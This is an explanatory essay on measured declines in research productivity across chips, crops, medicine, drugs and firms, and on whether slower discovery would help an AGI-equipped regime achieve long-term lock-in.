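# Falling research productivity as a natural brake on technological change

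## What is the argument that slower discovery would steady a permanent regime?

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research yields. Economists who measure it mostly find that it is falling. Rich countries employ far more researchers than they did two generations ago, but their technology improves no faster. If the fall continues, technological change may slow without anyone deciding to slow it.

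Growth economists care about falling research productivity mainly because it affects living standards. It also bears on whether a government equipped with advanced artificial intelligence could hold power for thousands or even millions of years. Past regimes have fallen partly because of inventions, such as weapons or new ways of spreading ideas. The brake argument is that if inventions came more and more slowly, an AI-equipped government would have less to cope with.

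### How economists measure discovery

The usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. A factory that makes 2% more cars this year with the same workers and machines has raised its TFP by 2%. Better designs and methods are the most likely cause, but because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of other changes, such as workers moving from badly run firms to well run ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, drawing on the economist Paul Romer, that someone who builds a second factory has to pay for more machines and workers but can reuse the blueprints. Once a discovery exists, everyone can use it at the same time and for as long as they like.

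Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, count ideas in a particular unit. For them an idea is a discovery that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so that a steady flow of ideas gives exponential growth, the kind in which a quantity doubles again and again at equal intervals. The input is research effort. To measure it they divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives an "effective number of researchers". A country that spends $100 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If spending and wages both double, it still has 1,000. Research productivity is what links the two:

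growth rate of TFP = research productivity × research effort

Suppose a country's 1,000 researchers produce total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 2% a year. After 35 years, TFP has doubled and is still growing by 2% a year, but the country now has 4,000 researchers. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, because it takes four times as many people to produce the same growth rate. The growth figures alone don't show this decline. Whenever the growth rate stays constant while research effort rises, research productivity falls by the same factor.

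The size of the decline depends partly on the choice of unit. In index points, the 1,000 early researchers added 2 a year and the 4,000 later ones add 4, so the yield per researcher has halved, a much smaller decline. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Many growth models, including Romer's, assume that research productivity is constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, with no natural brake. Bloom and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption and found evidence against it nearly everywhere they looked. For instance, they estimate that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

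### A regime that could last for millions of years

The political half of the argument starts from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it technically feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An institution could preserve a detailed specification of its goals without loss by storing whole digital minds in many places and correcting every copying error. With enough investment, it could run on AI systems that pursue those goals competently and faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself, it could keep pursuing its agenda for at least millions of years.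 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are somewhat less sure that the AI systems would stay faithful. They mostly discuss what is feasible and say little about whether anyone would want such an institution.

Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of the world, such as who rules, is very likely to persist for a very long time. On Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, an extremely well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about the long-run outcome before lock-in, but would see a real chance of far fewer outcomes afterwards. A regime can therefore be locked in even if its leaders are free to change course, as long as they almost certainly won't. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of this prospect in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He doubts that one power would take over suddenly, and expects any power that did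 so to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, though it would still have ruled for a very long time by then.

Continuing invention can make a regime of this kind less stable. New technologies can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. The AI systems that run the regime also have to apply old goals to situations that its founders never imagined, and what the systems learn might change those goals, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that purely technical progress is unlikely to have this effect. If a regime depended on an older and more predictable kind of AI, it would also have to stop anybody else from building a better one.

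Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe two ways a regime could avoid being destabilised by new technology. One is technological maturity, the point at which every major technology that is possible already exists, so no further invention can upset the regime. The other is deliberate stagnation, in which a regime that feared new dilemmas enough could forbid further progress. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. But to enforce a ban, the regime must police everyone capable of research, and if it stops progress too early, it may lack the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If progress slowed on its own, the regime would at least not need to do this policing.

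### The brake argument, premise by premise

1. New technology unsettles regimes. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), observes that innovations have often driven social change by disrupting existing power structures. Francis Fukuyama ran into an older form of the same thought after writing *The End of History*. According to Prospect's *After humanity*, the criticism that hit home most with Fukuyama was that history could not end while science went on making dramatic discoveries. It is less clear how much of the unsettling is technology's doing. Rulers also die, fall out with their generals and lose wars, and slower invention would not by itself prevent any of that.

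2. Discovery gets harder as it proceeds. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI and the long-term future, compares research to mining. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, doubts that a clone of Beethoven born today would reach Beethoven's stature, because earlier composers have already taken what was easiest to find. On this view the decline lies in the ore and not in the miners, and reforming the culture of research would help only a little. But economists measure the decline through growth, and growth may be the wrong gauge. As the title of the working paper *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* suggests, researchers might be finding ideas as readily as ever while the economy gets less growth out of them.

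3. Research effort cannot grow for ever. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes more than fifty years of unusually fast American growth to rising education, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of effort going into research. None of these can rise without limit. Karnofsky makes the same point about people: once everyone has a decent shot at becoming an innovator, only a larger population (or something that works like one) can add more. Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, expects population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, taking innovation down with it. There is a physical ceiling too. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* cites Hanson's thought experiment of an economy that goes on doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years. That comes to some 667 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^200, in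 a visible universe with roughly 10^80 atoms. The doubt is whether any of these ceilings is near. Jones points to the many talented people in China and India, and the many women, who never had the chance to do research.

4. So the pace of change must fall. Take the country with 4,000 researchers and freeze its research staff. If each doubling of TFP goes on raising the necessary effort fourfold, the next doubling takes about 75 years instead of 35, and by the end of it growth is down to 0.5% a year. The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns percentages, and nobody has shown that regimes fall in proportion to percentage growth. At the end of those 75 years the 4,000 researchers are still adding 2 index points a year, exactly as much as the original 1,000 did. And one invention in a slow century may be enough to bring a government down.

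5. AI does not cancel this. It might seem to, since machines could do the work of the missing researchers. The economist Matt Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automation makes growth accelerate rapidly, but only if it covers the whole of invention. Where people still have to do some sufficiently important part of the work, that part is a weak link: an essential task that is hard to speed up and so limits the whole process. Growth in the model then stays steady. This gives the brake argument less than it needs, because steady growth is not slowing growth. And automation may turn out to be complete, or as good as complete, in which case discovery could speed up enormously before any limit on machines or energy began to bite.

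6. So the regime's task gets easier. Its founders' instructions go on fitting the world for which they wrote them, and fewer novelties call for suppression. Against this, stagnation may itself weaken a regime. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from decentralised exploration and that centralised control risks stagnation. Frey's leading example is the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first man into orbit and still collapsed. The case carries over only in part. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A world government would have no abroad.

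### Two literatures that seldom meet

The premises about difficulty and effort come from growth economics, and those about regimes come from writing on lock-in. Nobody appears to have combined them into one argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do cite economists on AI and growth, but for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that a society with AGI could be rich enough to afford stability. Their case rests on technological maturity and on a regime's power to impose stagnation. They do not use measurements of research productivity or cite Bloom and colleagues. They discuss the speed of change as a reason for rulers to want lock-in. AGI could cause so much technological and political upheaval in a single year that people in power might need far more stable institutions just to keep their position, or stay alive, for the length of a human lifetime.

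MacAskill comes closest to making the brake argument, writing that even if technological maturity is a long way off, technological change and the disruption it brings would "naturally decelerate" as people explore more of the possible innovations. The passage links the difficulty of discovery to the security of rulers in a couple of sentences, but it cites no measurements and leaves out the limit on research effort. MacAskill also assumes throughout that the slowdown would come only after AGI sets off an explosion of new technology, in which civilisation makes many of the relevant inventions within years or decades.

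Karnofsky makes the two halves of the argument in separate essays. The essay on ideas predicts eventual stagnation unless something like advanced AI arrives. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky goes through the reasons why past emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were, and remarks in passing that the rate of improvement "has to trail off at some point". But Karnofsky suggests that a slowdown could make rulers keener on permanence, which is separate from whether it would make them safer. Most governments today want to make life better, so they have a reason to leave room for change. Once there is little left to improve, more of them might prefer to keep things as they are.

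A related argument does not depend on a ruler. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers the possibility that competition between states, firms and other actors will lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. At present, technology changes so fast that the most advantageous practices at one stage become obsolete before they can spread everywhere. If technology stagnated, the most advantageous practices could spread fully and stay dominant indefinitely. Assadi's example is the spread of farming, which left early farmers worse fed and sicker than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. Farming's dominance lasted until the industrial revolution changed what was advantageous, and after a permanent slowdown there might never be another such revolution.

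## How far has output per researcher fallen?

Most of the support for the second premise of the brake argument, that discovery gets harder as it proceeds, comes from one article, which Bloom and colleagues released as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They try to refute the null hypothesis that research productivity is constant. If it were, a country that doubled its research effort would double its growth rate, and a country that permanently subsidised research would grow permanently faster. So they looked for cases where research effort had risen a great deal and checked whether growth had risen with it.

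### The American economy since the 1930s

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research output by average TFP growth in each decade. Their spending figure is the national accounts' estimate of investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also covers software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average wage of men with at least four years of college.

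Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or about 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5.1% a year. Most of the fall, a factor of 23, comes from effort rising without a matching rise in TFP growth, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from TFP growth slowing. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) quotes the published article's rule of thumb that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

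Research productivity fell less regularly than a 13-year halving time implies. It fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, partly because TFP growth recovered strongly in the 1990s. At the later pace, it takes more than 25 years to halve, so projecting the 13-year figure forward assumes that the steeper decades are typical.

Growth in research effort has begun to slow. Slides that Bloom and colleagues prepared in 2018 show that American research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002, but by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. In Japan the rate dropped from 3.3% to 0.5%. Total factor productivity growth in American private business slowed too, from 1.2% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.7% in 2003–2015. This is roughly what we would expect if the brake argument were right, since it holds that technology slows when research effort grows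 more slowly. But the evidence is weak, because the later period covers only a dozen years and includes a financial crisis.

### Why they also look at single products

Figures for a whole economy can show falling research productivity even if it is constant for every product. Suppose a country makes ten products, each with 100 researchers who improve it by 2% a year. Later it makes twenty products, each still with 100 researchers and still improving by 2% a year. Total research effort has doubled and growth has not changed, so measured productivity has halved, even though productivity for each product is the same as before. Several growth theorists made this argument in the late 1990s to defend the assumption of constant productivity. Bloom and colleagues answer it by measuring growth and effort within a single product, where the number of products cannot distort the result.

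The opposite worry is that each technology runs into its limits while new ones keep arriving, as electricity and later the semiconductor did after steam. Research productivity would then fall for every product but hold steady for the economy. The national figures count against this, because new kinds of product also contribute to national growth.

Among their caveats, Bloom and colleagues list two remaining ways to defend the claim that research productivity is constant. There may be ever more varieties within corn or within computer chips, or productivity may be constant only in inventing entirely new kinds of product, and that kind of research may not have expanded. They find the second possibility odd, because it would mean that research had not grown in the one area where its productivity was holding up.

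They chose products with good data on both improvement and research effort, so the sample is not random. They considered several other technologies but dropped them because they could not measure the research effort. These included the internal combustion engine, the speed of aircraft, the price of light, the efficiency of solar panels and the cost of sequencing a human genome. Sequencing has become cheaper very quickly, so leaving it out may bias the sample. Still, the product they treat in most detail has also improved quickly.

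### Computer chips, step by step

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The calculation goes like this.

1. Bloom and colleagues take the growth of chip density as the output. It has held at about 35% a year since the early 1970s. (With continuous compounding, that rate doubles a quantity in two years.)
2. They add up the R&D spending of Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other firms. Many of these firms make other things too, so they count only part of the spending, using the share of each firm's patents that fall in the semiconductor class.
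3. They divide this spending by wages, as for the whole economy. The effective number of researchers turns out to be 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971.
4. They divide the growth rate by the number of researchers. The growth rate is the same in both years, so research productivity in 2014 is one eighteenth of what it was. If 100 researchers could keep Moore's law going in 1971, it took 1,800 in 2014.
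5. Eighteen is slightly more than four doublings, and 43 years passed, so the industry had to double its research staff about once a decade. That is a fall in productivity of 6.8% a year, which the published article rounds to 7%.

It is much more certain that output per researcher fell than by how much. The fall ranges from 8-fold with a narrower definition of the relevant research to 26-fold with a broader one. When Bloom and colleagues measure output by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of by density, they get a 5-fold or 11-fold fall. The fall for Intel alone is 347-fold, but Intel was a very young company in 1971, and almost any start-up that became a giant would show a similarly large fall.

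Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling a team less than doubles what it finds. Bloom and colleagues ignore this in their main figures. One common adjustment implies that 18 times as many people do only about 9 times as much useful research, in which case productivity would have fallen about 9-fold. The industry would still have had to double its staff every decade to keep up the pace.

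Chips are also the case in which the choice of unit matters most. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold over 43 years of Moore's law, so each researcher in 2014 added more than a hundred thousand times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. But each doubling of density became harder to achieve. Chip progress did not slow during these decades because firms hired researchers fast enough to offset any natural brake.

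### Crops and diseases

Bloom and colleagues measure growth in yields per acre for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms. They count research effort in two ways. The narrow count covers research that improves the plant itself, through cross-breeding, genetic modification and resistance to insects or herbicides. The broad count adds research on crop protection, such as better pesticides.

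Between 1969 and 2009, narrow research on corn rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of corn yields fell by more than half. Research productivity, measured as the yield growth rate per researcher, therefore fell 52-fold. Measured in extra bushels per researcher, it still fell roughly 25-fold, because yields only about doubled over the period. Soybean research grew just as much, but soybean yields grew slightly faster at the end of the period than at the beginning, so productivity fell 19-fold.

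For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life gained as death rates from a disease fall, then divide by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or of clinical trials alone. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than one. Output here is counted in years rather than as a percentage, so measuring progress in growth rates cannot explain the decline.

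The medical figures are rougher in other respects. Research productivity in both cancer series rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so Bloom and colleagues suggest that discovery may get easier in some fields before it gets harder. The results also depend heavily on how effort is measured. From 1975 to 2006, productivity for all cancers together fell 4.8-fold when effort is measured by clinical trials, but only 1.2-fold when it is measured by publications. If running and publishing trials became more common for reasons unrelated to research effort, the number of trials would overstate how much the effort to find cures had grown.

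### New drugs and Eroom's law

In 2012, before Bloom and colleagues wrote about the pharmaceutical industry's declining research productivity, Scannell and colleagues described it as Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. According to the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. The industry's tools improved enormously over the same period. Laboratories learned to test compounds in bulk, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of computing.

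The hundredfold figure somewhat overstates the decline in output per researcher because it adjusts spending for inflation but not for wages, which rose faster than prices. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust for wages, found an 11-fold fall between 1970 and 2007, according to their published article as quoted by Conversable Economist. Eroom's law at its average pace would give a fall of about 17-fold over the same years. Either way, the decline is steep, and it comes almost entirely from rising spending, because the number of drug approvals stayed between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010.

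The decline then partly reversed. Drug approvals roughly doubled, and Bloom and colleagues' measure rose from an eleventh of its 1970 level in 2007 to a fifth by 2014. According to the OECD essay, this improvement was modest compared with the earlier fall, and each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Investors' returns have not recovered. In the early 1960s drug companies earned about twice as much as they spent on research, and now they spend more on research than they earn.

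Drug approvals seem to have leveled off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, down from 50 the year before, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*. The 2025 total was close to the average for the previous few years and above the average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 had a designation for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. These counts leave out spending, so they do not give a new value for Eroom's law. But if approvals hold steady, research productivity will keep recovering only if companies cut their research effort. The jump after 2010 looks more like a one-time increase than a new trend.

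### Company accounts in three countries

Chips and corn might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined the accounts of publicly traded American firms from 1980 to 2015. They measured output as growth in a firm's sales, stock-market value, number of employees or sales per employee, averaged over a decade, and effort as the firm's R&D spending, again divided by wages. Measured by sales growth, research productivity fell 3.9-fold among the 1,712 firms they could compare across two decades, 9.2-fold among 469 firms across three, and 40-fold among 149 firms across four.

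The working paper states that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample. This is true of the firms with three or four decades of data, but not of the much larger two-decade group, where productivity rose at 22% of firms and fell at no more than 78%. Hardly any firms fit the assumption of constant productivity, since fewer than 5% in each group saw it change by less than 1% a year.

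This is the weakest part of the American evidence. A firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides its discoveries, and Bloom and colleagues measured only decades in which a firm grew, because they reasoned that innovation does not make a firm shrink. When they relaxed that rule, the three-decade fall shrank from 9.2-fold to between 6-fold and 8-fold. When they used sales per employee as the measure of output, it was only 2.5-fold. The OECD essay describes another problem, in data on drug companies. Success in research depends partly on luck, and firms attract notice after they succeed. Their later results then drift back towards the average, so a sample of well-known firms will tend to show declining productivity even if the industry as a whole has none. A similar drift could account for some of the fall among listed firms.

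The economists Boeing and Hünermund repeated the exercise with firms in Germany and China, using data from 1992 to 2019. They estimate that research productivity fell by 5.2% a year in Germany. At that rate it halves every 13 years, the same as in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy. In China they estimate a fall of 23.8% a year, which halves productivity about every three years.

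The German figure is good evidence that the decline is not limited to the United States. The Chinese figure is 23.8% a year, which would cut productivity more than tenfold in a decade and is far faster than the decline in any of the American product studies. Part of the Chinese decline is probably due to slowing catch-up growth. Chinese firms spent much of this period adopting techniques that foreign firms already used, and growth of that kind fades as a firm catches up, however easy or hard new discoveries are.

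### Where the fall is slow or absent

Clancy reviewed this literature for the OECD and found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate about how to interpret them. The table lists the main results. The figures on drugs per dollar come from the OECD essay, those on German and Chinese firms come from Boeing and Hünermund, and the rest come from the working paper or slides by Bloom and colleagues.

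| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn, plant research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Soybeans, plant research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 9 |
| Wheat, plant research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
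| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold | 21 |
| Cotton, plant research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 21 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (rose 1.7-fold) | – |
| New drugs, effort adjusted for wages | 1970–2015 | 15-fold | 4.9-fold | 20 |
| New drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar | 1950–2010 | – | about 100-fold | 9 |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 |
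| All cancers, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 14 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold | 19 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| US firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | 9-fold | 6 |
| US firms, by sales per employee | three decades | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 15 |
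| German firms | 1992–2019 | – | 5.2% a year | 13 |
| Chinese firms | 1992–2019 | – | 23.8% a year | 3 |

Cotton is the only clear exception to the decline over a whole period. With crop protection included, its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. Research productivity for all cancers, measured per publication, fell so slowly that halving would take more than a century, and a modest change in the data could eliminate the decline. Drugs after 2007 and cancer before the mid-1980s are exceptions over shorter periods.

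In many rows, the fall in productivity is close to the rise in effort because output kept growing at about the same rate. Part of the difference between fields therefore reflects how quickly each one expanded, and a field that added few researchers was unlikely to show a large fall. There is a separate dispute over whether all the extra researchers were needed, or whether something else kept growth from responding to them.

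The most useful case for the brake argument would be a field in which research effort stayed flat for decades, since the argument rests on the expectation that worldwide research effort will do the same. None of these fields quite qualifies, but wheat and cotton come closest, because their research effort, including crop protection, only about doubled in forty years. The growth rate of wheat yields roughly halved, which is consistent with the argument, but that of cotton yields nearly tripled.

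## Are ideas harder to find, or only harder to turn into growth?

Most economists who dispute Bloom and colleagues' conclusion still accept the arithmetic. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, recalculated the national figures using their own research spending series and research price index. They found that American research effort rose about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015, and that productivity growth per unit of effort fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005. Bloom and colleagues had found a 41-fold fall over roughly the same period. Yet Alston and Pardey deny that this shows researchers have become less productive.

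The disagreement over what the ratio measures matters for the brake argument because governments have to cope with inventions, and growth statistics may be a poor guide to the number of inventions.

### Equal steps and shrinking percentages

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage gain. Clancy, in the review for the OECD, uses corn to show how much measured research productivity depends on that definition. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was growth of 1.5% a year when yields were 100 bushels per acre, but only 1% when they reached 150. Research productivity therefore fell by a third in percentage terms but did not fall when measured in bushels.

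Clancy warns that the real calculations are less simple, and on Bloom and colleagues' count of corn researchers the yield in bushels fell too.

The whole economy may work like the cornfield. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% of TFP in the first year. After forty years TFP had roughly doubled, so the same increase was only 1.2%, and after sixty years it was 1%. On this account, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s needs no special explanation, because the percentage growth rate falls whenever TFP rises by the same amount each year.

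Philippon tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extending both to 2019. The two fit the early years about equally well. After 1983, the straight line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve ran far above it.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) made the comparison more formal. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) They began with a 90% prior probability on exponential growth and updated it according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. Data up to the 1960s hardly changed the odds, but data up to the end of the century put the additive model's probability close to 100%. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries. They claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and they could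 not rule out a gentler curve than the exponential. In a later version, Callum Jones and colleagues limit their main claim to the United States and say the international figures are consistent with it.

The straight line also has kinks. Philippon finds that the size of the yearly step changed in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, and links these changes to industrial revolutions and the spread of electricity. In the 2026 estimates, the American step more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950. Neither model could have forecast that increase. A regime that lasted thousands of years might have many such kinks, which the additive model cannot predict.

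Research productivity has also fallen even if growth is additive. If a fixed number of researchers raises productivity by the same amount each year, a growing number should raise it by more each year. American research effort multiplied after the war, but the yearly increase in productivity stayed the same size, so each researcher contributed less even in absolute terms. Callum Jones and colleagues concede that their model "does not solve the research productivity puzzle".

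### Is TFP the wrong yardstick?

Because TFP is a remainder, its growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often to other parts of the country. Crop yields are a flawed measure of research for a similar reason. The essay in Asterisk gives a hypothetical example in which breeders release better seed every year, but farmers do not hear about it or consider it too risky. Yields would then stall despite the better seed.

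Alexey Guzey and co-authors went further, arguing in 2021 that nobody should ever use TFP to measure innovation. As Clancy summarises their case, progress consists mostly of creating new kinds of technology, as when people invented the car instead of breeding faster horses.

The medical figures of Bloom and colleagues are a partial test of this. They count a year of life saved the same whether it comes from antibiotics, chemotherapy or gene therapy, and they still show a decline.

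The choice of output measure can also mislead within a single industry. In another essay for the OECD, Kressel agrees that doubling the number of transistors on a chip has become harder, but points out that engineers also work on other goals, such as using less energy. Some of the research that Bloom and colleagues count as an input to Moore's law may therefore have produced gains that they don't count as output.

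These are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the national decline, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it happened. If TFP growth had been 2% a year in the 1930s and had kept pace with the 23-fold rise in research effort, it would have reached 46% a year by the 2000s. Measurement errors would have to be enormous to hide growth that fast.

### Research that takes decades to pay off

Alston and Pardey object mainly to how Bloom and colleagues handle timing, because they compare growth with the research under way at about the same time and treat a discovery's effect as permanent. In farming, research takes years, and farmers take more years to adopt the results. Later, pests adapt or a better variety comes along, and the discovery stops being useful. Agricultural economists therefore usually assume that the benefit of a year's research starts at zero, climbs to a peak and fades away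 after 35 to 50 years. In their models, productivity depends on the stock of knowledge still in use.

Studies of industrial research commonly assume that 15% of the stock of knowledge goes out of date every year. If a laboratory adds 15 units of knowledge a year, its stock will settle at 100 units, where each year's additions only replace what goes out of date. Productivity then stops growing, although the researchers find as much as before. A statistician who measured research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers would conclude that it had fallen to zero.

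Alston and Pardey applied this approach to American wheat, measuring output by the number of new varieties that farmers planted. Farmers grew 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. They adopted about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year in the 1990s and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists fluctuated around 200 from 1970 onwards. The two sides disagree about inputs too, since Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure of wheat research rises sixfold between 1969 and 2009. Relative to the stock of past research, the flow of new varieties fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and has risen since about 2000.

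Wheat yields nevertheless rose in a straight line, so their percentage growth slowed. Alston and Pardey explain that many new varieties suit particular local conditions or replace ones that have lost their resistance to disease. Without these varieties, yields might have fallen. This is a fair defence of the breeders, but it also means that the amount of progress per variety can change. If breeders release many more varieties than before and yields still rise by about the same number of bushels a year, each variety adds less to yields than it used to.

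Delay alone cannot explain the long decline either. If research effort grows by 4% a year, comparing today's growth with the effort of twenty years ago more than doubles measured research productivity. But it raises the figure for every year by the same proportion, so measured productivity falls just as fast as it does without the lag.

Alston and Pardey also point to the financial return on agricultural research. A survey of 492 studies, with 3,426 estimates, found returns as high as ever. But a discovery that raises output by 1% is worth more money in a larger economy, so returns can stay high even if each dollar of research raises output by a smaller percentage.

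This objection actually implies a stronger brake than Bloom and colleagues predict. In Alston and Pardey's model, steady growth requires research spending that keeps growing. If spending levels off, productivity growth eventually falls to zero, even if researchers are as good as ever at making discoveries.

### Counting patents across the whole economy

Counting wheat varieties is one way to measure ideas directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025, revised 2026), Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas do something similar for the American economy, using patents. Their panel covers nearly all private nonfarm firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and matches them to their patents. Because patents take years to be granted and longer to prove influential, the patent counts end in 2016 and the measures of patent quality end in 2011.

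Fort and colleagues start from the same puzzle as other researchers, since research spending in their data roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth, whereas Fort and colleagues look separately at whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

They find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They adjust for consumer prices; adjusting for wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would have made the increase larger.

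Among publicly listed companies, however, the kind whose accounts Bloom and colleagues examined, patents per dollar ended the period lower than they began. Listed firms' share of domestic patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%. A study limited to large, listed manufacturers would therefore leave out a growing part of American invention.

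Fort and colleagues also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to win about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it won about 4.6% more. The response has become stronger, though patents still rise by a smaller percentage than spending. These are correlations, and something else, such as a promising new market, could have raised both research and patents.

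Finally, Fort and colleagues tested whether firms were winning fewer patents over time than expected from their research. Only two of the 18 versions of this test showed a clear long-run decline, but one of them used the most obvious measures, plain patent counts and reported research spending. They accept that this result gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to find.

### Patents and growth

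The link between patents and growth has not weakened. In 1977–1982, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker tended to grow 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points.

Fort and colleagues then estimated how much of patenting firms' total sales growth their patents could predict, and found between 1 and 4 percentage points in every five-year period, with no clear trend. But the growth that neither patents nor hiring could predict fell from 8 points in 2002–2007 to slightly below zero in the decade after that. They conclude that firms still find ideas and benefit from them, but that something else is holding growth back.

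Fort and colleagues discuss a difficulty here. If research spending tripled and remained as effective as before at producing growth, the growth that patents predict should also have risen, but it did not. Part of the explanation is again the difference between counting steps and measuring percentage growth. Suppose a firm with 100 patents wins 10 more in a year, so its stock grows by 10%. Later it has 1,000 patents, spends three times as much on research and wins 50% more patents per dollar. It now wins 45 a year, but its stock grows by only 4.5%. Each dollar of research produces more patents but adds a much smaller percentage to the stock.

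That cannot be the whole answer, because the total stock of American patents grew faster towards the end of the period than at the beginning, though with large swings. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the country's stock of ideas grew at a rising percentage rate without producing faster economic growth.

### Can patents stand for ideas?

Firms seek patents for many reasons. Some patent defensively, to keep competitors out, while others keep their inventions secret instead. Patent offices can also become stricter or more lenient. If firms began to patent inventions they used to keep secret, patents per dollar would rise without any increase in ideas.

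Fort and colleagues adjust for changes that affect all firms in the same five-year period. This helps them estimate how extra research affects a particular firm, but it does not protect their other two results from such changes. A more lenient patent office would directly raise the number of patents per dollar. It would also raise every firm's patents relative to its research, which could hide a real decline in ideas.

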